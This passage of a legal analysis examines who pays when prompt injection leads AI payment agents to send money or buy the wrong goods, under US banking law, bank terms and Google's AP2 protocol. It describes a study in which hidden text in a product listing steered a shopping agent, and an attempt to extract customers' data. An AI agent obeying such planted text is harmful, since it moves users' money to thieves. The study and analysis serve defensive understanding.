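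The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* give the homeowner some support. They treat a payment as unauthorized if a third party made it with credentials stolen in a data breach or obtained through "fraudulent inducement." So a consumer who reads a password aloud to a caller posing as the bank can recover the money. It would be strange to protect that consumer and not the homeowner, who told the thief nothing. But the FAQs concern a thief who gets into the account himself. Regulation E also already has strange results that favor banks, since a person tricked into sending the money personally usually has no claim. The bank would say the homeowner's case is closer to that one, because the thief tricked her software into sending the money.

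*New Reg E Liability* (2026), by the Iowa lawyer Lande, raises another possibility, that a consumer might have been fraudulently induced to give the agent payment details. That argument would work well if the agent were a fake built to steal money, since its operator would have obtained the login through fraud. It does little for the homeowner, whose agent was legitimate software that a stranger later misled. Lande also points out that the consumer must have received no benefit. The homeowner can show this easily, but it is harder for a shopper whose agent followed instructions in hidden text and bought an overpriced laptop, because the shopper received the laptop.

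If the supplier held the login, the bank's reading is probably stronger today. The comment on exceeded authority closely fits a misbehaving agent, and no official text deals with a stranger who manipulates someone else's agent. The homeowner's reading is more plausible if she ran the agent herself, because the bank then can't identify a person to whom she furnished access. She would still have to persuade a judge that the thief, and not her own software, initiated the payment. The Consumer Bankers Association treats the act's application to agents as uncertain, even though its members would benefit from a firm answer that consumers pay.

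The homeowner can at least protect herself from a second loss by telling the bank that transfers through the agent are no longer authorized. The exception then no longer applies, even if the agent still has her login, and the bank would have to treat another payment to the thief as unauthorized.

### Credit cards

Credit cards fall under the Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z, which cap a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use at $50. These rules have no exception for access that the cardholder furnished. A card payment is unauthorized if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. Giving an agent a card number probably creates at least apparent authority to shop with it, so the bank could make much the same argument as under Regulation E.

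Card agreements often reinforce the cardholder's liability for purchases by anyone allowed to use the account. Citibank's terms for one store card make the cardholder pay for such purchases "even if you did not intend to be responsible for those Transactions." That clause would not make a thief's purchase authorized, but an issuer might describe an AI agent's purchase as one made by a permitted user.

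A cardholder is still better off in practice than the homeowner, because she can dispute a charge before paying it, while the homeowner's money has already left the bank account. The major card networks also give consumers more protection than federal law requires. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for lower fees may route payments through newer systems, such as those for stablecoins, that lack these protections. A consumer who told an agent to find the cheapest way to pay could unknowingly lose a right to dispute the charge.

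### Whether the caps reach consumer wires

If the agent had sent the $4,000 by wire, the homeowner might have no federal protection. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act excludes transfers that a bank makes for a consumer through a service not designed mainly for consumer transfers, and banks have long applied that exclusion to consumer wires. Her claim would then depend on Article 4A and the bank's security procedure.

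The attorney general of New York challenged that view in *New York v. Citibank*, a suit filed in January 2024. She alleged that thieves had broken into customers' online accounts and wired away their savings, and that the bank had refused refunds the act entitled them to. In January 2025, Judge Oetken of the federal court in Manhattan declined to dismiss the main claims. He held that the exclusion covers the movement of money between banks, but not the consumer's electronic instruction to her own bank or the resulting debit to her account. On this reading, the caps apply to a wire that a thief orders through a consumer's online banking.

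The bank objects that a wire is one transaction, and that Congress excluded it as a whole. Dividing it also changes how state law applies, because Article 4A does not cover a transfer if the federal act governs any part of it, so a decision about the customer's first instruction could remove many consumer wires from Article 4A altogether. Citibank appealed the question to the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit before any trial. That court's ruling binds federal trial judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, but not judges elsewhere.

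The case concerned thieves who logged in themselves, so even a complete victory for the state would not decide who bears the loss when injected instructions cause an agent to send a wire. It would let the homeowner make the arguments above, with the burden of proof on her bank. Without a ruling for the state, she could lose simply because her agent paid by wire instead of ACH.

### Four firms refuse outside agents

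Banks restricted AI agents without waiting for courts to decide these questions. In one week of October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the brokerage Charles Schwab said that outside AI agents could not move customers' money, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Schwab was blocking Muse, an assistant Meta launched in September, dozens of times a week. The firms still let approved services read balances.

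*Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports the banks' reasons. Citi said it wanted to safeguard customers' accounts and information. Bank of America told CNBC on October 14 that its limits would remain while it worked out who is ultimately liable for payments that AI authorizes, and that a person should approve money leaving an account. On its quarterly results call, JPMorgan spoke of "rogue agents" that could number in the thousands. It said it would block outside agents until its own protective tools were ready.

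These reasons are serious because a bank that must refund an unauthorized payment within federal deadlines must be able to tell who made it, and an agent using a customer's password looks much like the customer. A group of international banks had also warned in September, Revell reported, that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security.

Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. An agent that looks for better interest rates could move a household's idle cash every night. Albu cites a report by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, that compares the average 0.1% paid on US checking accounts with the 3.3% to 5% available elsewhere. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. JPMorgan is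 building its own cash-moving tool, Smart Cash, and Schwab is introducing an assistant called Charley. A critic can fairly say that the banks mainly object to other companies' software moving money out of their accounts.

The economist replies that cheap deposits fund lending, so a rapid outflow could hurt borrowers as well as banks. That may be true, but it is unrelated to prompt injection. Also, a rule against outside agents protects customers only if it keeps those agents out. Some customers will give agents their passwords anyway, and an agent that poses as a person gives the bank less information than one that identifies itself.

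Requiring human approval, as Bank of America prefers, would change who bears the loss as well as how often it occurs. If the homeowner's agent had prepared the $4,000 payment and she had tapped a button to approve it, she would have initiated the transfer herself, and a consumer who is deceived into initiating a transfer usually cannot recover under Regulation E. If the screen showed only the roofer's name, the approval step would have deprived her of a legal argument without giving her a real chance to catch the fraud.

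### What the new account terms provide

In November the banks shifted their attention from access to liability. *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026) summarized their message as telling customers they were on their own if an agent made a mistake or was hacked. *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026), on the South Korean news site Wikitree, reports that PNC and Citizens joined JPMorgan and Bank of America in changing their terms, with Citi's change coming the same week and Wells Fargo's taking effect on November 24.

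Citi's new terms are the most detailed. Citi (2026) added a Section H to its online user agreement, which covers consumers and some small businesses. The section cautions customers against using any outside AI agent with their accounts. If a customer gives one access anyway, Citi will treat whatever the agent does "as authorized by You," even if the agent's actions conflict with the customer's prompts. That description fits a payment caused by prompt injection almost exactly.

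Under the section, if the login leaks from the agent to anyone else, Citi will also treat that person's actions as authorized, and it disclaims any duty to investigate whether such actions were valid. The customer, not the bank, has to monitor what the agent does. The section also makes customers responsible for an agent's misinterpretations, unintended actions and excesses of authority, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law."

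The definition of an AI agent is broad enough that it could cover an ordinary bookkeeping program, because it includes software that takes "non-autonomous action" for a customer. It excludes agents that Citi supplies, so the homeowner would not have agreed to any of Section H's terms if Citi's own assistant had misread the invoice.

Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) sets milder terms. Requests that reach the bank through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you," and the bank may restrict or block those tools. A customer who lets another person use the account is also responsible for what that person does through Wells Fargo's own AI tools.

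The May 2026 version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already treated all transactions by a customer's representative as authorized, "including those you did not want or intend," and made the customer solely responsible for them "unless prohibited by applicable law." But it defined a representative as a person, so an AI agent did not clearly qualify. The November change removes that doubt, at least as a matter of contract.

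### Whether the terms bind consumers

Federal law sharply limits what these terms can do to a consumer. Under section 1693l of the act (United States Code, *Waiver of rights*, 2024), no agreement with a consumer may contain "a waiver of any right conferred or cause of action created" by the act. An agreement can add to the act's protections but can't reduce them. BankersOnline, a compliance site for bankers, gives the same answer to a reader who hoped to change the rule by contract.

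A bank would argue that Section H waives nothing, because a consumer is free to authorize whomever she likes and the clause only records that she has authorized her agent. That is true of part of the clause. If the law already treats the homeowner's payment as authorized because she furnished her login, she has no right to a refund for the clause to waive.

If the law treats the payment as unauthorized, however, the clause would take away her right to a refund, which section 1693l forbids. The definition depends on actual authority, which comes from what the consumer allowed, and a bank cannot create it for an unknown thief with a sentence in a standard form. Section H should therefore not change the result of the roofer example, because it is redundant if the bank's reading of Regulation E is right and void if the homeowner's is.

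The leaked-login clause is the most vulnerable. If a thief breaks into the supplier's computers, steals the homeowner's password and empties her account, she has not furnished the thief with anything. The CFPB's answer about credentials stolen in a data breach directly supports her against the bank. Citi could argue that she must bear the loss because she furnished the login to the supplier, but the exception covers only transfers made by the person to whom she furnished it.

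Other parts of the agreement conflict with the act in similar ways. The table compares them for a consumer's ACH payment and a small business's wire.

| Term in Citi's agreement | Consumer | Small business |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's actions count as the customer's | No effect on an unauthorized transfer | Some evidence of authority, but no substitute for Article 4A's tests |
| Actions with a leaked login also count | Void if a thief used the login | Binding only if the order passed a reasonable procedure |
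| Citi need not investigate the agent's authority | Cannot remove the duty to investigate a reported error | Largely consistent with Article 4A |
| The customer must monitor the agent | Cannot raise the caps | Cannot remove the right to a refund |
| Citi's records are conclusive without substantial contrary evidence | Cannot reverse the burden of proof | Cannot relieve the bank of proving verification |

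Citi's exception for "applicable law" makes its terms harder to challenge, because the bank can argue that they always yield to the act and therefore waive no rights. But the exception appears only in the sentence about an agent's errors and excesses, not in the ones about leaked logins and investigations. Even with the exception, a customer who reads that she is responsible for everything her agent does may never file a claim, because she is unlikely to know that Regulation E may provide otherwise.

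That practical effect could matter more than the legal one. A consumer who wins a lawsuit under the act can recover damages and legal fees, and sometimes triple damages if the bank rejected her claim without a reasonable investigation. But many customers have given up the right to sue. Wells Fargo's agreement sends most disputes to binding arbitration and waives class actions, which makes a $4,000 claim less attractive to a lawyer and a published decision less likely.

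The banks' ban on outside agents does not strengthen these terms. Citi's customers also agree not to give their passwords to anyone else, and the homeowner may have broken that promise. But under the official commentary, her liability for an unauthorized transfer depends only on how promptly she reported it. An agreement may lower the federal caps on liability but cannot raise them to penalize a customer for breaking its terms.

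### Whether the terms bind businesses

Section 1693l does not cover business accounts, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act protects only consumers. Article 4A has its own limit. Under section 4A-202(f), with narrow exceptions, a bank and its customer may not use an agreement to change the rules on authorized and verified orders, or the customer's right under section 4A-203 to show that the fraud came from outside. They can agree on a security procedure or have the bank bear more of the loss, but they cannot make the customer pay for an order when the statute puts the loss on the bank.

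Citi's terms for business accounts come close to that line. Under Section J, the customer represents that each individual with access has general authority to move its money. That is probably valid, because a business can give its treasurer as much authority as it likes. But the customer also accepts responsibility for unauthorized access by "third parties." Using that clause to make a business pay for a thief's wire that passed no reasonable security procedure would conflict with section 4A-202(f).

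Suppose the manufacturer in the invoice example had agreed to terms like Section H, though a company that sends $180,000 wires would more likely use a commercial service with its own contract. The bank would argue that the manufacturer authorized the wire in advance by agreeing that the agent's actions would count as its own, even if the agent departed from its instructions. This argument is stronger than it would be against a consumer, because agency law lets a principal grant authority as broad as it chooses, and an authorized order binds the customer regardless of the bank's security.

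The manufacturer would reply that if a bank could declare every order from an agent authorized, it would never need a reasonable security procedure for customers that use agents, and section 4A-202(f) would protect nobody. A court could accept both points by considering the clause, together with the agent's actual instructions, as evidence of what the manufacturer allowed its agent to do, while refusing to enforce it as a rule that every order is authorized whatever the evidence. The clause could then help the bank win a close case, but not a case in which the customer had clearly limited its agent to known accounts.

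The security terms in Section I raise the same problem. Customers acknowledge that Citi's procedures are "commercially reasonable and appropriate for you." The courts in Patco and Experi-Metal differed on how much weight such a clause deserves. Citi's customers also agree that by not using its mobile app they are declining an additional security procedure. This seems intended to bring them within the rule under which Choice Escrow lost, but Choice had explicitly refused dual control and signed a warning of the risks. A customer who never installed an app has made a much less informed decision.

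Another sentence in Section I would hurt the manufacturer more. It states that the security procedures are "not intended to detect errors in the content of your instructions," and that the beneficiary's bank may pay by account number even if the name doesn't match. A customer on those terms could hardly argue under section 4A-205 that its bank should have caught the unfamiliar account number, because that section requires an agreed procedure for finding such errors.

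Wells Fargo's May agreement creates a different risk for businesses, because any two-signature requirement on an account does not apply to electronic transfers. Even if a company's checks need two signers, someone with a single login may be able to send its money. A business that gives that login to an agent has no second approver unless it sets up dual control separately.

The ban on agents could help a bank more in a business case than in a consumer one. There, whether a procedure was reasonable depends partly on what the bank knew about its customer, and a bank that prohibits outside agents can say it believed a person held the login. This defense weakens if the bank can detect agents. A firm that blocks Muse dozens of times a week evidently recognizes some of them, and a bank that recognized the manufacturer's agent and accepted its wires anyway could not easily claim it didn't know.

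### The regulators' response

Regulators at first seemed sympathetic. Albu writes that they privately welcomed the October restrictions, although officials thought the law might need clarification on how customers authorize autonomous systems and who is liable when something goes wrong. Bank executives had contacted the Federal Reserve about the rapid growth in consumers' use of agents, and the Fed declined to comment.

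The liability terms have drawn a different reaction. On December 7, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) relayed a report that regulators were examining whether banks were unfairly trying to hold customers responsible for what AI agents do. Welcoming the restrictions is consistent with questioning the terms, because keeping an agent out prevents a payment, while letting it in and disclaiming liability for what it does leaves the customer with the loss.

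New legislation looks unlikely to settle the matter soon. In January, the Consumer Bankers Association said immediate changes to the law were unlikely and perhaps unnecessary, and suggested private rules binding banks, merchants and agent developers. It acknowledged that the Trump administration wanted AI tools to flourish. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect the growing use of agents to test consumer protection law and lead to litigation. The first court ruling on who "initiated" an injected payment would clarify the homeowner's position more than any of the terms banks wrote in November.

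## Google's Agent Payments Protocol: what a signed mandate proves

A bank login identifies the agent that sent a payment but is poor evidence of what the agent's owner allowed it to do. In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard meant to provide that evidence. It uses mandates, which are cryptographically signed records of what a user allowed an agent to buy or pay.

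Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for secure logins. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the protocol began with "pull" payments such as cards, and its roadmap includes bank transfers and digital currencies. AP2 is meant to give payment networks evidence on which they can base their own liability rules, but it does not itself determine who bears a loss.

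### Who signs and who checks

The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides each purchase between a checkout mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate, which covers how it may pay. The agent drafts both and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen that shows them to the user and collects her approval, for example with a fingerprint. The specification treats the agent as a potential attacker, so this screen must run on ordinary code without a language model.

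If the user is present, she sees the final purchase and signs "closed" mandates for it. If she wants the agent to buy something while she is away, she signs "open" mandates that set conditions, such as a maximum price. When the agent finds a purchase that meets the conditions, it signs the closed mandates with its own key and presents them together with the open ones.

| Mandate | What it records | Who signs | Who checks |
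|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | Permitted items and merchants | User | Merchant |
| Closed checkout | The final cart | User if present, otherwise the agent | Merchant |
| Open payment | Permitted amounts, payees and cards | User | Credential provider, card network and payment processor |
| Closed payment | The final amount, payee and card | User if present, otherwise the agent | Credential provider, card network and payment processor |

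The credential provider is the wallet, bank or other company that holds the user's card details and releases them for a purchase. It sees the amount and the payee, while the merchant sees the items. The merchant signs the cart's contents and price, and both closed mandates include a hash of that signed cart, a short code that changes if anyone alters the cart. The hash links the two mandates, so an agent can't use approval for one cart to pay for another.

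The bank that issued the card may see very little of this. It can receive the payment mandate and a signal that an agent is involved, and it can ask the user for more proof before approving the charge. But the specification does not require the bank to check a mandate unless it is also the credential provider.

AP2 also allows a trusted supplier to sign in place of the user. In the documentation's sample open mandate, the signing key belongs to the company that provides the agent. Such a signature proves that the supplier recorded the user's approval, which is weaker evidence than a signature from a key that only the user controls. If the user denied approving anything, the supplier would have to show what happened on its own screen, and it would have an interest in the outcome.

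### A pair of shoes for at most $200

The documentation's sample purchase is one pair of limited-edition gold sneakers, women's size 9, from one named shop for $199. Suppose the user tells her agent to buy them for no more than $200 as soon as they are in stock, and then leaves.

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate that names the shoes and the shop, and an open payment mandate with the $200 limit. The user reads and approves both on the trusted surface. The sample mandate expires after an hour, because AP2 recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish its task.
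2. When the shoes come into stock, the shop signs a cart with one pair at $199.
3. The agent signs closed mandates for that cart.
4. The credential provider confirms that $199 is within the limit and releases a payment token, a substitute for the card number that works only for this purchase.
5. The shop compares the cart with the checkout mandate, and its payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this cart. Both return signed receipts.

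If the price had risen to $249, the credential provider would have had to refuse, and the user could have returned to approve the higher price herself. The specification requires ordinary code to make these comparisons, so text that misleads the agent does not affect the credential provider's check.

The checks on the items and the shop are less reliable because the merchant performs them, and a thief who runs a fake shop can skip them. The user then relies on the payment mandate, which protects her only if it also lists the payees she accepts. Without that list, hidden text could send the agent to the fake shop, and a $199 payment there would satisfy the $200 limit. AP2's dispute procedure repeats the merchant's checks, so it would reveal the mismatch, but only after the thief had the money.

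### Injection before the signature

FBT Gibbons, an American law firm, describes AP2's mandates as a defense against prompt injection that alters an agent's instructions on their way to the merchant. Mandates do work against that kind of tampering, but a fraudster can also act earlier, while the agent is still choosing what to put in the mandate.

Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested this earlier stage in *Whispers of Wealth*. They built a shopping system on AP2 with four agents, one each for the shopper, merchant, payment processor and credential provider, all running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The shopper always asked for basketball shoes for outdoor use, and the researchers ran each test ten times with invented customer data.

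The first attack imitated a dishonest merchant who hides instructions in a product description. The agent ranked that merchant's product first in all ten trials, whereas it never ranked an irrelevant product first without the attack. In six trials, the product clearly contradicted the shopper's request, by being the wrong brand, for example. In the other four, it partly fitted the request, so it is harder to be sure that the hidden text caused the ranking.

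The second attack imitated a dishonest user trying to obtain other customers' data. It succeeded in two of ten trials, and in three more the system made a partial attempt to retrieve the data. This result may reflect how the researchers built their credential provider more than any flaw in AP2. They used a language model, which sometimes accepted a user's claim to be someone else. The current specification requires ordinary code to carry out a credential provider's checks.

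The study has other limits. Ten successes in ten trials are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate as low as about 69%. The researchers tested a single, now old model, using handwritten attacks and no defenses. They measured which product the agent ranked first and did not test payments to a thief. They also tested purchases with the user present, the focus of AP2's first version, so a real shopper would have had a chance to notice the wrong shoes before paying.

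Even so, the first attack matters for liability. Nobody forged or altered a mandate, so every signature would have been valid even though the merchant's hidden text had selected the product. If the user had been away, nobody would have looked at the shoes, and the agent could have bought any product that met her conditions.

### What a mandate proves in a dispute

A mandate is strong evidence when an agent breaks a stated limit. Suppose the agent in the shoe example had paid $350. The user's open mandate would show a limit of $200 and the agent's closed mandate would show $350, so nobody would need to reconstruct a conversation to decide what she wanted. The mandates would also show that the credential provider failed, because it should have refused the payment. Goodwin advises companies that offer agents to keep records of similar quality, since a voice prompt or a ticked box does not establish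 what the user reviewed and approved.

But a consumer who proves that her agent broke its limit may still not get a refund from her bank. If she paid from her bank account, the bank could rely on Regulation E's comment on exceeded authority to refuse. A mandate gives her two new answers. If the bank received the mandate, it knew the limit before it paid. She also gave the agent a token for one purchase, which is much less than general access to her account. I think the first answer is stronger, because the comment protects banks that could not have known about a private arrangement between the consumer and her agent.

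The evidence is much weaker when the fraud stays within a broad limit. If the user had asked for any running shoes under $200 from any shop, hidden text could steer the agent to a worthless pair at $199, and every check would pass. The merchant would then produce a valid mandate, and the user would have to prove that hidden text, not her own loose instructions, led to the purchase.

The mandates can't help her with that. AP2 describes them as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw", but they record the terms of the purchase, not the web pages the agent read. She would need the agent's logs and a copy of the page as it was that day. AP2 does not require anyone to keep either, and rules on how long to keep the mandates themselves are also outside its scope.

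A user who was present is in an even weaker position, because she approved the shoes herself. AP2 protects her better than an approval screen that relies on the agent's summary, since the shop has signed the description and price. The hidden text would instead have affected which products the agent showed her, and the mandates don't record the ones it left out.

A mandate also doesn't recover any money by itself. One of AP2's sample programs pays through x402, a system for sending stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar. FBT Gibbons points out that x402 has no way to reverse a payment or charge it back to the merchant. A user could therefore have perfect proof that her agent broke its limit and still have to sue to recover the money.

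### Whether a mandate can be a security procedure

Card payments fall outside Article 4A, so its rules would apply to a mandate only when a business uses the mandate to order a wire or another bank transfer. The current version of AP2 allows for payment methods that push money to the merchant, and developers can define new ones.

A signed mandate could then serve as a security procedure, since a digital signature is much like the codes that the statute accepts. Agreement is the harder requirement. If the manufacturer and its supplier adopt AP2 between themselves, they have agreed on nothing with the bank, which was the customer's problem in the Hegira case. The bank and the manufacturer would have to settle at least these points:

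- which keys the bank accepts, and whether the supplier may sign for the manufacturer
- that the bank receives the open and closed mandates and checks both before it sends the money
- which conditions the bank checks, including the beneficiary's account number
- how the manufacturer cancels a mandate, and how quickly the cancellation takes effect
- that the bank rejects any order from the agent that lacks a valid mandate

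AP2 identifies a merchant by an ID, a name and sometimes a website, which is enough for shopping but leaves out the bank account number. In the invoice example, the thief kept the steel vendor's name and changed only its bank details, so a mandate to pay that vendor would not catch the fraud unless someone had tied the vendor's ID to a verified account. AP2 lets developers add new kinds of conditions, and one on the account number would close this gap.

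AP2 could also help if the steel vendor sent its bills as signed carts and the agent accepted nothing else, because the thief could not produce a signed cart without the vendor's key. The agent would lose that protection if it still paid ordinary invoices from a shared mailbox.

A narrow mandate would protect the manufacturer by requiring the bank both to follow the agreed security procedure and to obey the mandate's limits as restrictions the manufacturer had placed on its payment orders. The second requirement matters because the courts in Patco held that a cap on transfers is not a security procedure. Even under that ruling, a bank that ignored a signed limit on amounts or payees could not treat the order as verified.

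A broad mandate could leave the manufacturer worse off than a plain login. Suppose its treasurer had signed an open mandate to pay any invoice up to $200,000 that matched a purchase order. The injected wire for $180,000 would meet those terms. The bank could use the mandate as evidence that the manufacturer authorized the wire or, if that argument failed, as proof that the order passed the agreed procedure.

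The manufacturer would reply that the procedure was not commercially reasonable, because the agent signed the closed mandate itself. A prompt-injected agent signs whatever payment it makes, so its signature adds no more protection than a second login code. A court should therefore give little weight to the agent's signature and examine how strict the conditions in the open mandate were. If an employee signs each closed mandate instead, the arrangement resembles dual control and is much easier for the bank to defend.

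### Visa, Mastercard and American Express

Most purchases by shopping agents will probably go through a card network, and the networks have their own rules on who bears a loss. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that under the older rules, cardholders generally owe nothing for unauthorized purchases. The issuing bank refunds them and can then pass the loss to the merchant's side, unless the merchant shows that the purchase was properly authorized and authenticated. A valid mandate would be much better evidence of this than a card number alone.

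Visa has the most explicit rules for agents. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates them to April 18, 2026. For each purchase, Visa checks the agent's request for card details against the instructions the user authenticated, then checks the merchant's charge against that request. Visa's *Security and Trust* gives the example of a user who wants a pair of shoes for no more than $100. On July 2, Visa announced live purchases by agents using this system at four merchants in Europe, with cards from more than 30 issuers.

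These checks should stop an agent that exceeds a price limit. If the agent makes a bad choice within its limits, the cardholder apparently pays. TinyFish, which publishes a newsletter on AI agents, quotes a Visa rule that makes cardholders responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction." Taken literally, the rule also makes cardholders responsible when a thief deceives the agent.

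The cardholder still has her rights under Regulation Z, which a network's rule cannot take away, and she can dispute the charge on ordinary grounds. If a fake shop never ships the shoes, she can claim nondelivery without proving anything about hidden text. If the shop ships an overpriced pair exactly as described, she can't claim nondelivery and has to argue, despite Visa's rule, that the purchase was unauthorized.

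Visa has not published a way to resolve that argument. A cardholder who denies an online purchase still uses the same dispute category, according to TinyFish, and neither Visa nor Mastercard has a public dispute code for agents. Visa's rules require companies to keep order confirmations for 120 days, but a confirmation doesn't show why the agent chose the product. Visa's *Designing for autonomous payments* (2026) lists the allocation of liability among the things that still have to evolve.

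Mastercard has published less. As of April 2026, FBT Gibbons found no mention of agents in Mastercard's public transaction rules, although the network runs a program called Agent Pay and issues special tokens for agents. Anyone asking who bears the loss must therefore infer it from rules that divide purchases into those the cardholder starts and those a merchant starts later with stored card details. An agent's purchase fits neither category well. The cardholder is absent, and if the agent chose the merchant, she may never have dealt with it before. In September, *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reported that Visa and Mastercard had both released products for managing agent risk and were working with Ant International on a shared way to identify agents. Better identification would show which agent made a purchase, but it would not settle who pays when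 a known agent is fooled.

On April 14, 2026, American Express announced purchase protection that covers some losses from mistakes by registered agents. Few people were using agents to shop at the time, according to Fortune (2026). Under the terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, the company must have received the cardholder's "authenticated purchase intent" from the agent, and the purchase must differ from that intent. Luke Gebb, an American Express executive, told Musat of the trade publication The Paypers that this record is a structured, user-approved statement of what the agent may do. An open mandate in AP2 serves much the same purpose.

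The protection covers the full price and other reasonable charges, but only on US credit cards issued by American Express, and only after the cardholder has tried to return the purchase where possible. It may not apply if the instruction was subjective, such as a request for the "best" product. When American Express published these terms, the protection was still only planned, and the company had not finished its specification for registering agents. The company also reserved the right to change the terms at any time.

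Under these terms, protection depends on what the agent bought, not why. If hidden text makes the agent buy the wrong shoes, the purchase deviates from the recorded intent and should qualify, although the terms refer to agent "error" and never to fraud by outsiders. The protection does not apply if the hidden text makes the agent choose a poor product that fits the recorded intent.

| Network | Agent breaks a recorded limit | Thief misleads the agent within its limits | Main point left open |
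|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | Network checks should stop the purchase; if they fail, the rule points to the cardholder | Cardholder, unless an ordinary dispute succeeds | How a dispute takes account of the user's instructions |
| Mastercard | No public rule specific to agents | No public rule specific to agents | Whether the purchase counts as the cardholder's own |
| American Express | American Express, once the protection starts | Cardholder, unless an ordinary dispute succeeds | Whether deception by a thief counts as agent error |

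Worldpay, a payment processor, also considers it largely unresolved how the merchant, the card issuer and the agent's platform share liability for anything beyond straightforward fraud. Goodwin expects large merchants to use their bargaining power to shift the risk of disputed purchases to the agent's platform by contract, while small merchants are less likely to manage this.

At a banking conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Mandates would make that rule practical, since they record the instructions in a form that anyone can check. But the rule would not cover a loss where a thief tricks an agent into making a payment that its broad mandate allows, because the agent has not exceeded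 its instructions. To recover that loss from the provider, the user would have to show that the provider should have built an agent that was harder to fool.

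## Claims against the payee's bank and the agent's supplier

Suppose a court finds that the manufacturer in the invoice example authorized the $180,000 wire, or that the wire was a verified order, so the manufacturer can't recover from its own bank. It is still short $150,000. It has an excellent claim against the thief, but he may be impossible to find. In that case, it must seek the money from the bank where he collected it, the company that supplied the agent, or an insurer.

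The payer may be tempted to sue the payee's bank, because the bank could have noticed that the wire named a steel company but the account belonged to someone else. In March 2025 the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit decided a case with very similar facts, except that the thief had fooled a person rather than an AI agent.

### Studco's four payments

Studco Building Systems, a metal fabricator in Webster, New York, had bought steel from Olympic Steel for over nine years and paid its invoices by ACH. Judge Niemeyer's opinion in *Studco Building Systems US, LLC v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union*, published on FindLaw, describes how a thief who had hacked Studco's email system diverted those payments. In October 2018, posing as an Olympic account manager, he told Studco by email that Olympic was changing banks. An account specialist at Studco asked for the new details and received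 them, but nobody called Olympic to check.

Studco then sent four payments, totaling $558,868.71, to an account at 1st Advantage, a credit union in Newport News, Virginia. Each payment named Olympic as the payee, but the account belonged to Lesa Taylor, a longtime customer of the credit union. She had answered a job advertisement and evidently believed she was handling money for real estate professionals. The FBI never identified the thieves, nobody recovered any of the money, and Studco had to pay Olympic again.

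The Studco case is the closest human counterpart to an injected invoice. Like the manufacturer's agent, Studco's specialist took a familiar vendor's new bank details from an incoming message, and the company then used them to pay a real debt with valid credentials. The main difference is that Studco's staff could have spotted the fraud. The emails came from "Olysteel.net" instead of Olympic's real domain, Olysteel.com, and gave telephone numbers in two states. An Ohio steel company also had no obvious reason to bank with a small credit union in Virginia.

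The credit union's software compared the name on each incoming payment with the name on the account, and it flagged all four of Studco's payments. But it produced hundreds to thousands of such flags a day, some for differences as minor as a missing middle initial, and nobody read them. The trial judge held the credit union liable because it would have found the mismatch if it had exercised due diligence.

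### Why the payee's bank usually wins

The Fourth Circuit reversed. Under section 4A-207, when a payment order gives a name and an account number that belong to different people, the payee's bank may rely on the number unless it knows about the conflict. The commercial code defines knowledge as actual knowledge, so an individual employee at 1st Advantage had to know about the conflict at the time of the deposit, and it wasn't enough that the bank should have known.

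The official comments in the D.C. Council's *Misdescription of beneficiary* explain that the rule preserves the benefit of automation, since banks process most incoming payments by machine, using the number alone, and a person would otherwise have to compare names. The drafters also thought it fair to leave the loss with the customer who dealt with the impostor and supplied the wrong number. That reasoning applies to an agent as well as a clerk, since the manufacturer's own software supplied the thief's number. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Studco's appeal in October 2025, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court declines to review Fourth Circuit ruling limiting beneficiary bank* (2025).

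Unread alerts counted against Ocean Bank in Patco but not against 1st Advantage. Ocean Bank had to show that it used a reasonable procedure to protect its own customer, while a payee's bank has no duty to the sender to check whether the payee's name matches the account number. This gives the payee's bank an incentive not to check, which is presumably the point of the title of the law firm Katten's note on the 1st Advantage decision, *The More You Know Can Hurt You*.

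Judge Wynn, who agreed with the outcome, thought the evidence that the credit union knew of the mismatch was stronger than his colleagues did. On October 25, Taylor's attempts to wire money overseas set off a sanctions alert, and the credit union's compliance manager opened an investigation into her account. If anyone had glanced at the payment reports, the mismatch would have been obvious. The credit union still accepted two more deposits, totaling more than $150,000. A manufacturer whose agent pays a thief repeatedly should therefore ask when the thief's bank began to investigate him and which records its staff opened.

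New rules may produce more of this evidence. Since June 19, 2026, every bank that receives ACH payments has had to maintain procedures for spotting incoming credits obtained by fraud. Nacha, which writes the network's rules, lists warning signs in *Risk Management Topics*, such as a large payment that is unusual for the account or a burst of payments into a new one. The rules don't require a bank to check before it posts the money. Nacha also says they don't change liability under Article 4A or create a duty to anyone except Nacha, so a victim can't sue for a breach of them. But an employee who reviews a flagged payment and sees that the name doesn't match the account has actual knowledge of the mismatch, at least for the next payment.

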